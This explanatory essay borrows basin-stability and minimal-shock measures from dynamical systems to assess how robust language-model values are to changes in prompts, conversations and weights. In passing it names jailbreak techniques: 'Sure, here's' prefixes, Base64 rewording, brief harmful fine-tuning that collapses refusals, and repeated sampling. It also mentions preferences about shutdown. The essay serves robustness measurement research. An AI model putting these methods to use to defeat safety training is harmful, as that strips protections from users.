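# Estimating how large a perturbation a model's values can absorb before they flip

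## Two ways to ask how robust a model's values are

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies that build these models train them to behave in certain ways, such as declining to help with crimes or judging a quarrel without flattering the person who describes it. People call this training alignment and loosely refer to the behaviour it produces as the model's values. Rewording a request, having a long conversation beforehand or training the model a little further may turn a refusal into an answer. The model's values are more robust if it takes a larger change to do this.

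Researchers mostly measure a model's robustness by trying to get it to answer a set of harmful requests and reporting the share of attempts that succeed. Ecologists and power engineers study an older version of the problem, which is how well forests and electricity grids withstand disturbances. In one of their methods, they instead disturb a simulated system at random many times and report how often it recovers.

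### One request and three places to push

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. Anyone can download its weights, the about seven billion numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a user types "Can you guide me to create a phishing website?" and the model declines. Someone who wants a different answer, or only wants to know how firm this one is, can intervene in three places.

The nearest thing to perturb is the prompt, the text of the request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the source of the phishing example, mentions two crude changes. One tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and the other rewrites the request in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

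A perturbation can also come from the earlier conversation, which the model reads along with the request. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted passages of 5 to 400 tokens into runs in which a model repeatedly read its own output. Such a perturbation need not be hostile. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes deliberate persuasion from text that accumulates while a model reads or does research.

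Finally, one can perturb the weights, either by adding random noise or by training the model a little further. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added noise to four open models in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on harmful examples. It learned to open its answers with "Sure, here is", and its refusals collapsed, while its mathematics and coding scores held up. Adding noise requires a copy of the weights, but further training sometimes doesn't, because some developers offer it as a service. Peng and colleagues cite a study that removed GPT-4's safety protections by sending 340 training examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though OpenAI keeps the model's weights private.

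A *perturbation* is any such change of measurable size to a system's state or to a model's prompt, conversation or weights. The size may be the number of words altered, the number of tokens inserted, or the length of the change to the weights, treated as a single vector. These units can't be converted into one another, so a model cannot be "twice as robust" to changes in its prompt as to changes in its weights.

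### What a study of values records

Studies can't observe a model's values directly, so they give the model text, record its output and sort that output into classes. The results depend a good deal on how they sort it.

Refusals are the most common case. Peng and colleagues gave each perturbed model 80 harmful requests and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. This method is fast, but it can misclassify replies. A base model without safety training repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the keyword search counted the repetition as a refusal.

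Other studies collect moral verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Each verdict fell into one of five classes: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict. When the models answered in free prose, another model assigned the class. Two people who checked a sample of 100 such answers agreed on the class in 66% of cases, and in 89% when the only question was whether the narrator was to blame.

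A third kind of study makes the model choose between options. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then concrete dilemmas that set one value against another. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats the same discrepancy as a gap between stated and revealed preferences. Stated preferences come from abstract questions, such as which of two values matters more, and revealed preferences come from the actions a model picks.

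Such a result may depend on the question format as well as the model. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five question formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another came from the particular combination of model, format and outcome. The remaining 12.4% would have persisted across formats. These were preferences about the models' own treatment, and refusals may well be steadier, but the same caution applies because a study measures a behaviour together with the label it gives that behaviour.

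A *flip* is therefore a change of label from one class of verdict or behaviour to another, such as from refusing to complying. Whether a change counts as a flip depends on how finely the classes are divided. A move from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" is a flip under the five-way scheme, but not if the labels only distinguish whether the narrator is to blame.

### A ball in a valley

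The vocabulary for pushes and recoveries comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to fixed rules. For example, a ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a small push, but a hard enough push sends it over a ridge and it settles in the next valley.

The bottom of the valley is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that the system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the system settles to that attractor, here the ground between the ridges. A push is a perturbation, and a push over the ridge causes a flip. The *perturbation distribution* is not part of the landscape. It is the rule someone uses to draw the test pushes, and it determines how long they tend to be and which directions are likely. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*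 (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) describes it as encoding what one knows about which perturbations are relevant and how likely each is.

The picture of a ball in a valley can be misleading because it only fits systems that always move downhill on some surface, and many systems do not. For example, a pendulum with friction under a steady turning force can either come to rest at an angle or rotate forever. The perpetual rotation is also an attractor, but the picture cannot represent it.

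A more serious problem with the analogy is that a ball rolls back after a small push, whereas altered weights stay altered and a reworded prompt only produces an answer. In those cases the label stays the same within some region, but nothing moves the model back toward a centre. Whether a language model has an attractor at all is a separate question. A running conversation fits the analogy better, because each output becomes part of the next input. But the model picks its words partly at random, so two runs can diverge even without a perturbation.

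A valley drawn on paper has only two sides, so anyone can find the nearer ridge by trying both. But the weights of Qwen2.5-7B can move in about seven billion independent directions.

### A minimum and an average

The unperturbed state is $x_0$, a perturbation is $\delta$, its size is $\|\delta\|$, and the label of state $x$ is $L(x)$. For a pendulum, $L(x)$ is the attractor it reaches from $x$. For a language model, $L(x)$ is the class of its answer, and $x_0+\delta$ is the edited prompt, the longer conversation or the altered weights. This notation ignores randomness in the answers for now.

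The *smallest flipping perturbation* has size

$$\sigma = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : L(x_0+\delta) \neq L(x_0) \,\}.$$

This is a minimum over all directions, so no push shorter than $\sigma$ can cause a flip, whoever chooses it. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, call it the stability threshold and compare it to the bullet energy that a bulletproof vest is sure to withstand. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, call it the distance to threshold.

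The alternative is the share of perturbations that the system absorbs. If $\rho$ is the perturbation distribution, then

$$S = \Pr_{\delta \sim \rho}\left[\, L(x_0+\delta) = L(x_0) \,\right].$$

This average is a dimensionless number between 0 and 1. When $L$ records whether the system returns to an attractor, the average is called basin stability, and one estimates it by drawing pushes from $\rho$ and counting recoveries.

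Although $\rho$ does not appear in $\sigma$, $\sigma$ also depends on which pushes are possible, so it is not fully objective. Krakovská and colleagues give an example on a line, with a stable point at 0 and edges of its basin at $-\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the left edge is 0.1 away and the right edge is 10 away. If only rightward pushes ever occur, the relevant threshold is 10, a hundred times the distance to the nearest edge. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) includes this restriction in its definition by counting only states that the perturbation distribution can reach. Similarly, $\sigma$ for a chatbot behind a web page is a minimum over prompts and conversations, because its users cannot change the weights.

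If every push that $\rho$ can produce is shorter than $\sigma$, then $S = 1$. A finite sample cannot establish the converse, because even if the model absorbs a thousand pushes of a given length, another push of that length might flip its values.

### Where the attack count fits

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with under a given attack and number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate usually counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked. If the phishing request fails a hundred times and works once, it counts as one success.

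An attack is a search for a flipping perturbation. If it succeeds, $\sigma$ for that request is no larger than the change the attacker found. A failure shows only that this attacker found nothing with the method and effort used. So if the judge is accurate and the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of requests for which $\sigma$ lies within the attacker's reach. The rate can understate how vulnerable the model is in the worst case, and the estimate improves only when people search harder.

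Because a model's answers vary randomly, repeating a request raises the chance of getting a harmful answer. If each try gets one with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For one published attack that drew 392 responses per request, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance overall. That attack kept the request the same and varied only the model's sampling settings.

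### A flower with a large area and a near edge

Two dimensions are enough for the measures to disagree. Krakovská and colleagues describe a system in the plane with a stable point at the centre and a basin in the shape of a flower with seven petals. In the direction $\varphi$ the edge lies at distance

$$R(\varphi) = 1 + \varepsilon + \cos 7\varphi.$$

If the system starts inside the edge, it moves straight back to the centre, and if it starts outside, it moves away. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the petals extend 2.01 from the centre, and the area is $\pi\left((1+\varepsilon)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 4.8$, a little more than that of a disc of radius 1.2. Between the petals, the edge comes within 0.01 of the centre, and this distance is $\sigma$.

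For $q$ between $\varepsilon$ and $2+\varepsilon$, a push that moves the system a distance $q$ in a random direction lands inside the flower with probability $\arccos(q - 1 - \varepsilon)/\pi$. By comparison, a disc of radius 0.5 has about a sixth of the flower's area, but its $\sigma$ is fifty times larger.

| Length of push | Share absorbed, flower ($\sigma = 0.01$) | Share absorbed, disc ($\sigma = 0.5$) |
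|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0% |

The disc is far more robust than the flower when measured by the smallest perturbation that causes a flip. Which shape absorbs the larger share of pushes depends on their length, and the flower absorbs a much larger share of long ones. Ten random pushes of length 0.1 give an attacker a 77% chance of getting out of the flower, but an attacker who finds the edge and follows it inwards, as the search algorithm of Klinshov and colleagues does, needs a push barely longer than 0.01.

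The flower is an artificial case, but the two measures also disagree, more mildly, for the driven pendulum, which Klinshov and colleagues measured both ways. Once the steady force exceeded about 0.15 in their units, the nearest edge of the basin was in the direction of pushes against the force. Yet at every force they tested, the pendulum was more likely to absorb a random push against the force than one along it. Above 0.15, an engineer who relied only on the averages would therefore have protected the side where the edge was farther away.

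The gap between random and worst-case pushes grows with the number of dimensions. For a smooth edge and pushes of fixed length $q$ slightly above $\sigma$, Klinshov and colleagues estimate that the share of random pushes that escape shrinks like $(q-\sigma)^{(N-1)/2}$, where $N$ is the number of dimensions. If $q-\sigma = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, that share is about one in ten in two dimensions and about one in $10^{99}$ in a hundred. Random testing would then almost certainly never find an escaping push, although a push of the same length in the right direction still escapes every time. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast when they perturbed the weights of language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Within a certain distance, nearly all random directions left the models' scores unchanged, while a direction chosen by optimisation ruined them almost at once.

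The share of absorbed perturbations cannot by itself replace the smallest flipping perturbation, or the attack counts that stand in for it, because it does not determine the threshold. In the flower, $\sigma$ vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, while the share absorbed at length 1 stays at about a half. Any replacement would also need some knowledge of the shape of the edge. The share still has advantages. It does not depend on anyone's skill at finding attacks, and its sampling error can be calculated. It also suits accidental harm, since ordinary users, unlike attackers, do not search for the worst wording.

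## Basin stability: how often a system returns after a random push

Basin stability measures how stable a state is by the volume of its basin of attraction. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), working at a climate research institute, proposed it in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* to address a weakness in the standard method, linear stability analysis. That method approximates a system close to its attractor and calculates how fast a tiny disturbance dies away. For the ball in a valley, the result depends on the curvature at the very bottom, not on the distance to the ridge.

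### Speed of recovery and size of the basin

Menck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees take up water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain, so a dry region can keep its forest as long as enough of it stands. Let $C$ be the share of land under forest and $C_{\text{crit}}$ the share below which the trees die out. Then

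$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \begin{cases} r(1-C)C - xC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}} \\ -xC & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the rate of growth and $x$ the rate of death. The model has two attractors, a forest with cover $1 - x/r$ and a savanna with no trees. A drier climate raises $C_{\text{crit}}$.

Suppose $r = 1$ and $x = 0.2$, so the forest settles at 80% cover. Linear analysis shows that a small loss of trees near that point shrinks at the rate $r - x = 0.8$, whatever the value of $C_{\text{crit}}$. If $C_{\text{crit}} = 0.3$, the forest recovers from 70% of all possible starting covers. If drought raises $C_{\text{crit}}$ to 0.7, it recovers from only 30% of them, and clearing a little more than a tenth of the land turns the region into savanna.

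Basin stability also reversed linear analysis's ranking of networks. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 Rössler oscillators, chaotic systems of three variables each, and studied how well they stay in step. Linear analysis had suggested that random wiring is best for this, which was puzzling because brains and power grids have much more regular wiring. But basin stability fell roughly exponentially as the wiring became more random. The researchers conjectured that real networks are a compromise between linear stability and basin stability.

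### From an integral to a count

Written as an integral over the perturbation distribution, basin stability is

$$S = \int \mathbf{1}_B(x_0+\delta)\,\rho(\delta)\,d\delta.$$

The function $\mathbf{1}_B$ equals 1 inside the basin $B$ and 0 outside it. If $\rho$ is uniform over some region, $S$ is simply the share of that region's volume that lies in the basin. Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a large network, but Schultz and colleagues describe how to estimate it in four steps:

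1. Draw $N$ independent perturbations from $\rho$.
2. Apply each one and simulate the system until it is clear where it settles.
3. Count the runs that return to the attractor. Call this number $M$.
4. Divide, which gives the estimate $\hat S = M/N$.

The sampling error follows from elementary statistics. Each run yields 1 with probability $S$ and 0 otherwise. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the square is also $S$, and the variance of one run is $S - S^2 = S(1-S)$. Variances of independent runs add up, so $M$ has variance $N S(1-S)$. Dividing $M$ by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

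$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}.$$

For a given number of runs, the sampling error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A push to 100 Rössler oscillators has 300 coordinates, but each run still ends in a yes or no, and the error depends only on how much those answers vary. Mapping the whole basin is far harder. In *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction*, Datseris and Wagemakers (2021) label each cell of a grid with the attractor it leads to. With 21 points along each of ten dimensions, the grid has about 17 trillion cells, more than a typical desktop computer can hold in memory. For such systems they recommend random sampling, which measures the basin's volume but not its shape. Larger systems do make each simulation slower, though they needn't require more simulations.

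If 90% of 1,000 runs return, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000} \approx 0.0095$, or about one percentage point. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The formula is useless when every run returns, because it then gives an error of zero. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ draws is $(1-f)^N \approx e^{-Nf}$, which drops to 5% when $Nf$ is about 3. So when $N$ draws produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/N$, which is 0.3% for a thousand draws.

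Measuring rare failures takes many draws. When a small fraction $f$ of pushes cause failure, the relative error from $N$ draws is about $1/\sqrt{Nf}$, where $Nf$ is the expected number of failures. Measuring $f$ to within 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures. If one push in a million causes a failure, that takes about 100 million draws, and some basins are far too small for any feasible sample to hit.

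| Draws | Standard error if 90% return | Upper bound on failure rate if none fail | Lowest failure rate measurable to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 0.3% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.03 points | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| 100 million | 0.003 points | 0.000003% | 0.0001% |

### Pushing one node of a power grid

Every machine in a power grid has to turn at the same frequency, 50 Hz in Europe, and a large disturbance can knock the grid out of step and cause a blackout. A common simplified model gives each node $i$ a phase $\phi_i$ and lets it move according to

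$$\ddot\phi_i = P_i - \alpha\dot\phi_i - \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\phi_i - \phi_j).$$

Here $P_i$ is the power node $i$ feeds into the grid (negative if it draws power), $\alpha$ is friction, and $K_{ij}$ is the capacity of the line between $i$ and $j$. The speed $\dot\phi_i$ is the node's deviation from the grid's frequency. A single node connected to a large grid behaves like the driven pendulum.

Researchers usually push one node at a time and check whether the whole grid resynchronises. The probability that it does is the node's *single-node basin stability*. In *Learning Dynamic Stability Landscapes in Synchronization Networks*, Nauck, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 random pushes to every node of 20,000 artificial grids. Averaged over nodes, the basin stability was 0.84 in the smaller grids and 0.87 in the larger ones. In simulations based on the layouts of four real grids, the averages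 ranged from 0.84 for Great Britain to 0.93 for Spain. These simulations assumed that every line has the same capacity and every node supplies or consumes the same amount of power.

Simulating the artificial grids took about 500,000 processor hours. At the same average time per draw, the 100 million draws needed to estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate would take some 4,000 processor hours for a single node. To avoid such long computations, Nauck and colleagues trained neural networks that predict the results from a grid's layout in seconds.

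Nauck and colleagues have their networks predict more than one score per node, because a single score ties the user to one distribution of perturbations. They divide the possible pushes to a node into 400 cells by phase and frequency, and record the share of returns in each cell. A user who later decides that large frequency jumps are rare can give those cells less weight and recompute the average. Each cell contains only about 25 of the 10,000 pushes, so the standard error of its share can reach ten percentage points. Reweighting also can't account for pushes outside the sampled range or pushes that hit several nodes at once.

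### Basins with tangled boundaries

Basins often interlock in complicated ways. *Basins of Attraction* (2025), a catalogue of basin shapes, lists pushes to one node of the British power grid as an example where the outcome is uncertain. Near a boundary between interlocking basins, a rounding error can send a simulation into the wrong basin. Schultz and colleagues tested how much harm these errors do.

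The first simulation was of a pendulum with friction, driven by a force that varies over time. The pendulum has four main attractors, two in which it rotates and two in which it swings back and forth. The boundaries between their basins are fractal, meaning that they look just as intricate under any magnification. For an ordinary smooth boundary, the share of starting points with an uncertain outcome is proportional to the error $\varepsilon$ in the starting point. For a fractal boundary, it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{a}$, with $a$ below 1. If $a$ were 0.1, reducing the error tenfold would remove only about a fifth of the uncertain cases.

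Schultz and colleagues repeated the same runs, keeping between a few and 16 significant digits at every step of the calculation. Some of 50 fixed starting points led to different attractors at different precisions. But most estimates of basin stability from 1,000 starting points stayed within one standard error of the 16-digit result, with no systematic drift, probably because about as many runs strayed into each basin as out of it. One can therefore estimate the share of pushes a system absorbs without being able to predict its response to a particular push.

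Their other test case was a map that repeatedly transforms a point $z$ of the complex plane into $z^2 - (1+\lambda i)\bar z$, with $\lambda \approx 1.0287$. This map has three attractors with *intermingled* basins, meaning that any patch containing a piece of one basin with positive area also contains such pieces of the other two. Each basin is therefore *riddled*: every patch of it contains pieces of another basin with positive area. Extra precision never reveals a region that lies wholly inside one basin. The estimates differed from the 16-digit result by up to 50%, again without a pattern. They varied less when Schultz and colleagues sampled only close to one of the attractors, where its own basin fills nearly all of the space.

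They check for rounding error by repeating the estimate at lower precision. If the two results differ by less than the standard error, rounding has no significant effect.

### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error measures only random sampling error. The estimate also assumes that the perturbation distribution is justified, the end state is correctly identified, the simulation runs long enough and the draws are independent. Someone testing a language model must likewise assume that the choice of rewordings is justified, the classifier labels the answers correctly, the conversation runs long enough and the rewordings were produced independently.

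The perturbation distribution is the hardest choice to justify. Menck and colleagues drew the states of their oscillators uniformly from a box. They advise choosing the region so that basin stability usually exceeds one sixth, since 500 draws then give a relative error below 10%. This limits the sampling error but does not show that such pushes occur. Their qualitative conclusions held when they used a different box, but the numerical values are less certain. Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Basin Tracking*, repeated the experiment and found higher basin stability. They suspect that the method of numerical integration matters, but they also used a different box and set one parameter of the oscillators to 9 instead of the original 7. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

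Identifying the end state is easy if the attractor is a single point. Datseris and Wagemakers warn that for anything more complicated, comparing the last stretches of two simulated runs fails, because the runs may be at different places on the same attractor. They instead check whether a run keeps revisiting the same cells of a grid. This can also fail if the grid is too coarse. In one weather model, two attractors lie so close together that a grid with fewer than 100 cells per dimension would merge them. Power engineers use simpler rules. In *Asymmetry underlies stability in power grids*, a run counts as a return if the frequency comes within 0.3 Hz of its target and stays there until ten seconds have passed.

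Such a cut-off is unavoidable because most systems keep getting closer to their attractors without ever reaching them. It can also be used to exclude recoveries that are too slow to be useful. Under the original definition, a power grid that recovers after a month-long blackout counts as having returned. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) counts a return only if it is quick enough, or if the system stays within set limits on the way.

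Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, turn the cut-off into a measure of its own. *Finite-time basin stability*, $S(T)$, is the probability that a system gets back to a small zone around its attractor within time $T$. As $T$ grows, $S(T)$ approaches the ordinary $S$. They make the zone so small that starting from anywhere inside it, instead of from the attractor itself, changes the chance of absorbing the next push by at most $\varepsilon$. The *independence time* is how long it takes for $S(T)$ to come within a tolerance $\tau$ of $S$. If a system starts in the zone and $n$ pushes arrive at least that far apart, the probability that it stays in the basin throughout is at least

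$$(S - \varepsilon - \tau)^n.$$

For a driven pendulum, 20,000 draws gave a survival rate of $S \approx 0.987$ per push, and the independence time was about 100 time units for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The chance of surviving a hundred widely spaced pushes is therefore about 28%. The guaranteed minimum is lower, about 10%, because the bound is cautious.

Pushes can do more damage when they come in quick succession. Schultz and colleagues show a run in which basin stability was 1, so the pendulum would have recovered from any single push, but a rapid series drove it out of the basin before it could settle. A long conversation with a chatbot may resemble this case more than the single-push case, since every message is a new push.

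### Reusing old draws

Researchers often want basin stability over a whole range of conditions, for example at fifty coupling strengths. Ordinary sampling starts afresh at each value, even if the basin has barely changed since the last one. Haerter and colleagues save work by carrying the earlier counts over. For each end state $i$ they keep a running total $\alpha_i$. At the next value they make a few new draws, of which $c_i$ end in state $i$, and update the total to

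$$\alpha_i' = \gamma\alpha_i + c_i.$$

The forgetting factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of older results. The estimated share for each end state is its total divided by the sum of all the totals. Before each update, Haerter and colleagues check whether the old totals predict the new counts better than a nearly blank starting assumption does. If not, they infer that the basins have probably changed abruptly, discard the history and draw a large new sample.

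For the Rössler networks, the procedure used 20 draws per step, but 200 at the start and after each alarm. Alarms went off at about 8% of steps, so making 200 draws at every step would have taken 5.75 times as many simulations. The procedure's estimates typically differed from those of ordinary sampling by about four percentage points. When basin stability drifts steadily, the estimates also lag behind it by a little over two steps if $\gamma = 0.7$. The method might suit successive versions of a language model if behaviour changes gradually between most of them.

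The same continuity can speed up worst-case searches. Klinshov and colleagues searched for the nearest edge of the pendulum's basin under a range of forces. They started each search from the previous result, which cut the computing time about fivefold.

### The smallest shock that blacks out a grid

Basin stability is the most common measure of how well networks withstand large, sudden shocks, but it can understate the danger from particular shocks. Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, therefore look for the smallest perturbation that flips the system, which they call the *minimal fatal shock*. They record its length $\sigma$ and also its direction, which shows which parts of the network the shock hits and how hard.

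The search begins with random pushes from a ball around the attractor. Each time a push is fatal, the search shrinks the ball's radius to the length of that push and continues. After a set number of tries, it switches to optimisation. It keeps the length of the push fixed and turns the push toward the direction that takes the system farthest from its normal state over a set time. It then shortens the push slightly and repeats, until it finds no fatal push nearby.

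They applied this search to a model of the British grid with 120 nodes and 165 lines, in which half the nodes generate power and half consume it. They pushed only the frequencies, because phases and frequencies have different units and any measure of a push's size that combined them would be arbitrary. The minimal fatal shock involved many nodes. It slowed seven nodes in the far north most strongly and sped up others, especially distant ones in the northwest.

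A single line connects those seven nodes to the rest of the grid. In the simulated scenario, five of them consumed power and only two generated it, so the line was already close to its capacity. The shock widened the phase difference across the line until the line overloaded and the grid lost synchrony. Because the shock varied smoothly across the region, the grid evened out the phase differences slowly, which gave the load time to build up.

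Single-node basin stability can't reveal this pattern because each test push hits only one node. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) extends the method to pushes that hit several nodes, but with 120 frequencies to push, random draws would almost certainly miss the pattern. Even if a sample included a combination that causes a failure, the method would count it as one failure among many, without showing which line failed.

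The two methods agree about where grids are weak. Halekotte and Feudel note that earlier basin stability studies had already found trouble at dead ends and tree-like branches. Their own search also identified the mechanism, an overloaded bottleneck between a branch and the rest of the grid. Among the simple dead ends, it found that the most sensitive was attached to a well-connected node with six lines, where one might have expected the grid to be sturdy.

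Halekotte and Feudel can't prove that a shock they find is the smallest one, so its length is only an upper limit on $\sigma$, as with a successful jailbreak. They run the search many times from different random starts and keep the shortest result. The longer ones are also useful because they point to other lines that an engineer might want to reinforce. SciML's *Multi- and Nonlocal- Continuation*, a software tutorial, describes tools that can estimate both the size of a basin and the size of a push that leads out of it, so researchers needn't choose between the two approaches.

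## A ring of oscillators: three measures of one basin

The flower-shaped basin was designed to have a large area and a near edge. A ring of coupled oscillators has similar basins that nobody designed, in as many dimensions as there are oscillators. Physicists have disagreed about the size of these basins since 2006. For a closely related system, a mathematician has now proved formulas for a basin's volume, the smallest perturbation that causes a flip, and the *typical exit distance*, which is the distance to the first flip in a randomly chosen direction.

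### Twisted states

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a flashing firefly. Its state is a single angle, the phase $\theta$, like the position of a clock hand. Suppose $n$ identical oscillators stand in a ring and each one is pulled towards the phases of its two neighbours:

$$\dot\theta_i = \sum_{j\,=\,i\pm1} \sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

The sum adds the pulls of the two neighbours. The equation uses a frame that rotates at the oscillators' common speed, so an oscillator with no pull on it stands still. A neighbour slightly ahead speeds an oscillator up, and a neighbour slightly behind slows it down. The pull is strongest when the two are a quarter turn apart and vanishes at half a turn.

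If all the phases are equal, nothing moves. Nothing moves either if each oscillator is ahead of the previous one by the same angle, because the pull from one side cancels the pull from the other. The ring closes on itself, so these equal gaps must add up to a whole number $q$ of full turns. This number is the *winding number*, and the pattern is a *twisted state*:

$$\theta_i = \frac{2\pi q i}{n} + C.$$

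Synchrony is the case $q = 0$, and a negative $q$ means a twist in the other direction. A twisted state is stable if the gap is less than a quarter turn, which means $|q| < n/4$. With wider gaps, the pull weakens as two neighbours drift apart, so small disturbances grow. A ring of 83 oscillators therefore has 41 attractors, with $q$ from $-20$ to $20$. A perturbation shifts some or all of the 83 phases, and a flip is a change in the winding number at which the ring settles.

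### Two estimates of the same volumes

In 2006 Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan gave every oscillator a random phase, let the ring settle and recorded the winding number $q$. They repeated this many times, in effect estimating basin stability with perturbations drawn uniformly from the whole state space. The share of runs that ended at $q$ fell off as $e^{-kq^2}$, a bell curve centred on synchrony ($q = 0$).

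Such sampling looks hopelessly sparse. For 80 oscillators, a grid with only ten points per phase has $10^{80}$ points. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod (2017), in *The Size of the Sync Basin Revisited*, therefore measured each basin from the inside. They calculated the distance from each twisted state to the nearest saddle on the edge of its basin. A saddle is a balance point like a mountain pass, from which the system can fall either way. The distance turned out to be proportional to $1 - 4|q|/n$. If the basin is roughly an $n$-dimensional cube whose width is proportional to this distance, its volume is proportional to

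$$\left(1 - \frac{4|q|}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-4|q|}.$$

For 83 oscillators, the cube formula implies that the basin of $q=1$ is about a sixtieth the size of the basin of synchrony, whereas a bell curve a few twists wide implies that the two basins are similar in size.

Zhang and Strogatz repeated both kinds of measurement on a ring of 83 oscillators in *Basins with Tentacles* (2021). They ran up to ten million random starts. The estimates for $|q|$ below 7 had settled after one million, because the sampling error of a share does not depend on the number of dimensions. These estimates fitted the bell curve much better than the exponential. About one start in 3,000 ended at $q=6$, which fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.6. On that curve, the basin of $q=1$ is more than four fifths as large as that of synchrony. But none of the ten million starts reached a twisted state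 with $|q|$ above 8, so sampling could not test either formula for those 24 attractors.

For the local measurement, Zhang and Strogatz pushed the ring away from each twisted state in 1,000 random directions, a little farther each time, until it first settled into a different state. The exit distances were much the same in every direction, which explains why a cube had seemed a reasonable approximation. They then measured how far from each twisted state the random starts that ended there had begun. Nearly all had begun much farther out than any of the exits, so most of the basin lay beyond its apparent edge.

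Cubes built from the average exit distances of all 41 attractors fill about $10^{-34}$ of the space, though they are not particularly narrow. The space has 83 dimensions, and a cube's share of the volume is its relative width multiplied by itself once for each dimension. A cube 39% as wide as the space in every direction therefore fills $0.39^{83} \approx 10^{-34}$ of it.

### Heads and tentacles

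Zhang and Strogatz compare each basin to an octopus. The head is the rounded region around the attractor. The tentacles are long, thin extensions that wind between those of other basins through the rest of the space, and they contain nearly all of the basin's volume.

Zhang and Strogatz tested this picture by drawing each phase shift at random from $-\alpha\pi$ to $\alpha\pi$ and increasing $\alpha$ up to 1, where the pushed ring is in a completely random state. The chance of return levelled off and stayed roughly constant for $\alpha$ above 0.8, whereas it would have fallen to zero for long enough pushes if the basins were cubes. All 100 rays they followed from the synchronised state left the basin, but they often entered it again farther out. They define a basin as octopus-like if a ray in a random direction has a nonzero chance of crossing it in separate stretches.

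On the level part of that curve, the push is so large that the ring is about as likely to reach a given twisted state as it would be from a random start. If it does return, it has not really absorbed the push, because where it ends up barely depends on its state before the push. Basin stability averaged over very large pushes therefore measures how common an outcome is, and is a poor measure of how firmly the system held its original state.

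Zhang and Strogatz also have a counting argument for why tentacles should be common. Take a bounded space of width $L$ in each of $n$ directions, and suppose that every basin fits into a cube of width $\ell < L$. Filling the space then takes at least

$$\left(\frac{L}{\ell}\right)^n$$

basins. For $n = 83$ and cubes half as wide as the space, that is about $10^{25}$ basins. Even cubes 90% as wide would have to number more than 6,000, and the ring has 41 attractors. So if the number of attractors grows more slowly than exponentially with $n$, the basins can't all be confined to such cubes.

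The argument rules out one shape but doesn't establish which shape basins have instead. As Zhang and Strogatz acknowledge, a basin can also stretch across the whole space as a thick slab, and if a system has only one attractor, its basin fills the whole space. They predict tentacles because thin, winding shapes are the least constrained way to fill the space, but this is a plausibility argument, not a proof. The count also doesn't apply to systems whose number of attractors grows exponentially.

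### Reading the basin off the starting state

Simulations cannot show how the rarest basins scale, because no feasible sample would hit them. *The size of the sync basin resolved* (Groisman, De Vita and colleagues, 2025) uses probability theory instead. Let $\eta_i = \theta_{i+1} - \theta_i$ be the gap between two neighbours, measured the short way round, so it lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The winding number is the sum of the gaps divided by $2\pi$. In a random starting state, all the gaps but the last are independent, so their sum follows a bell curve, as sums of many independent quantities do.

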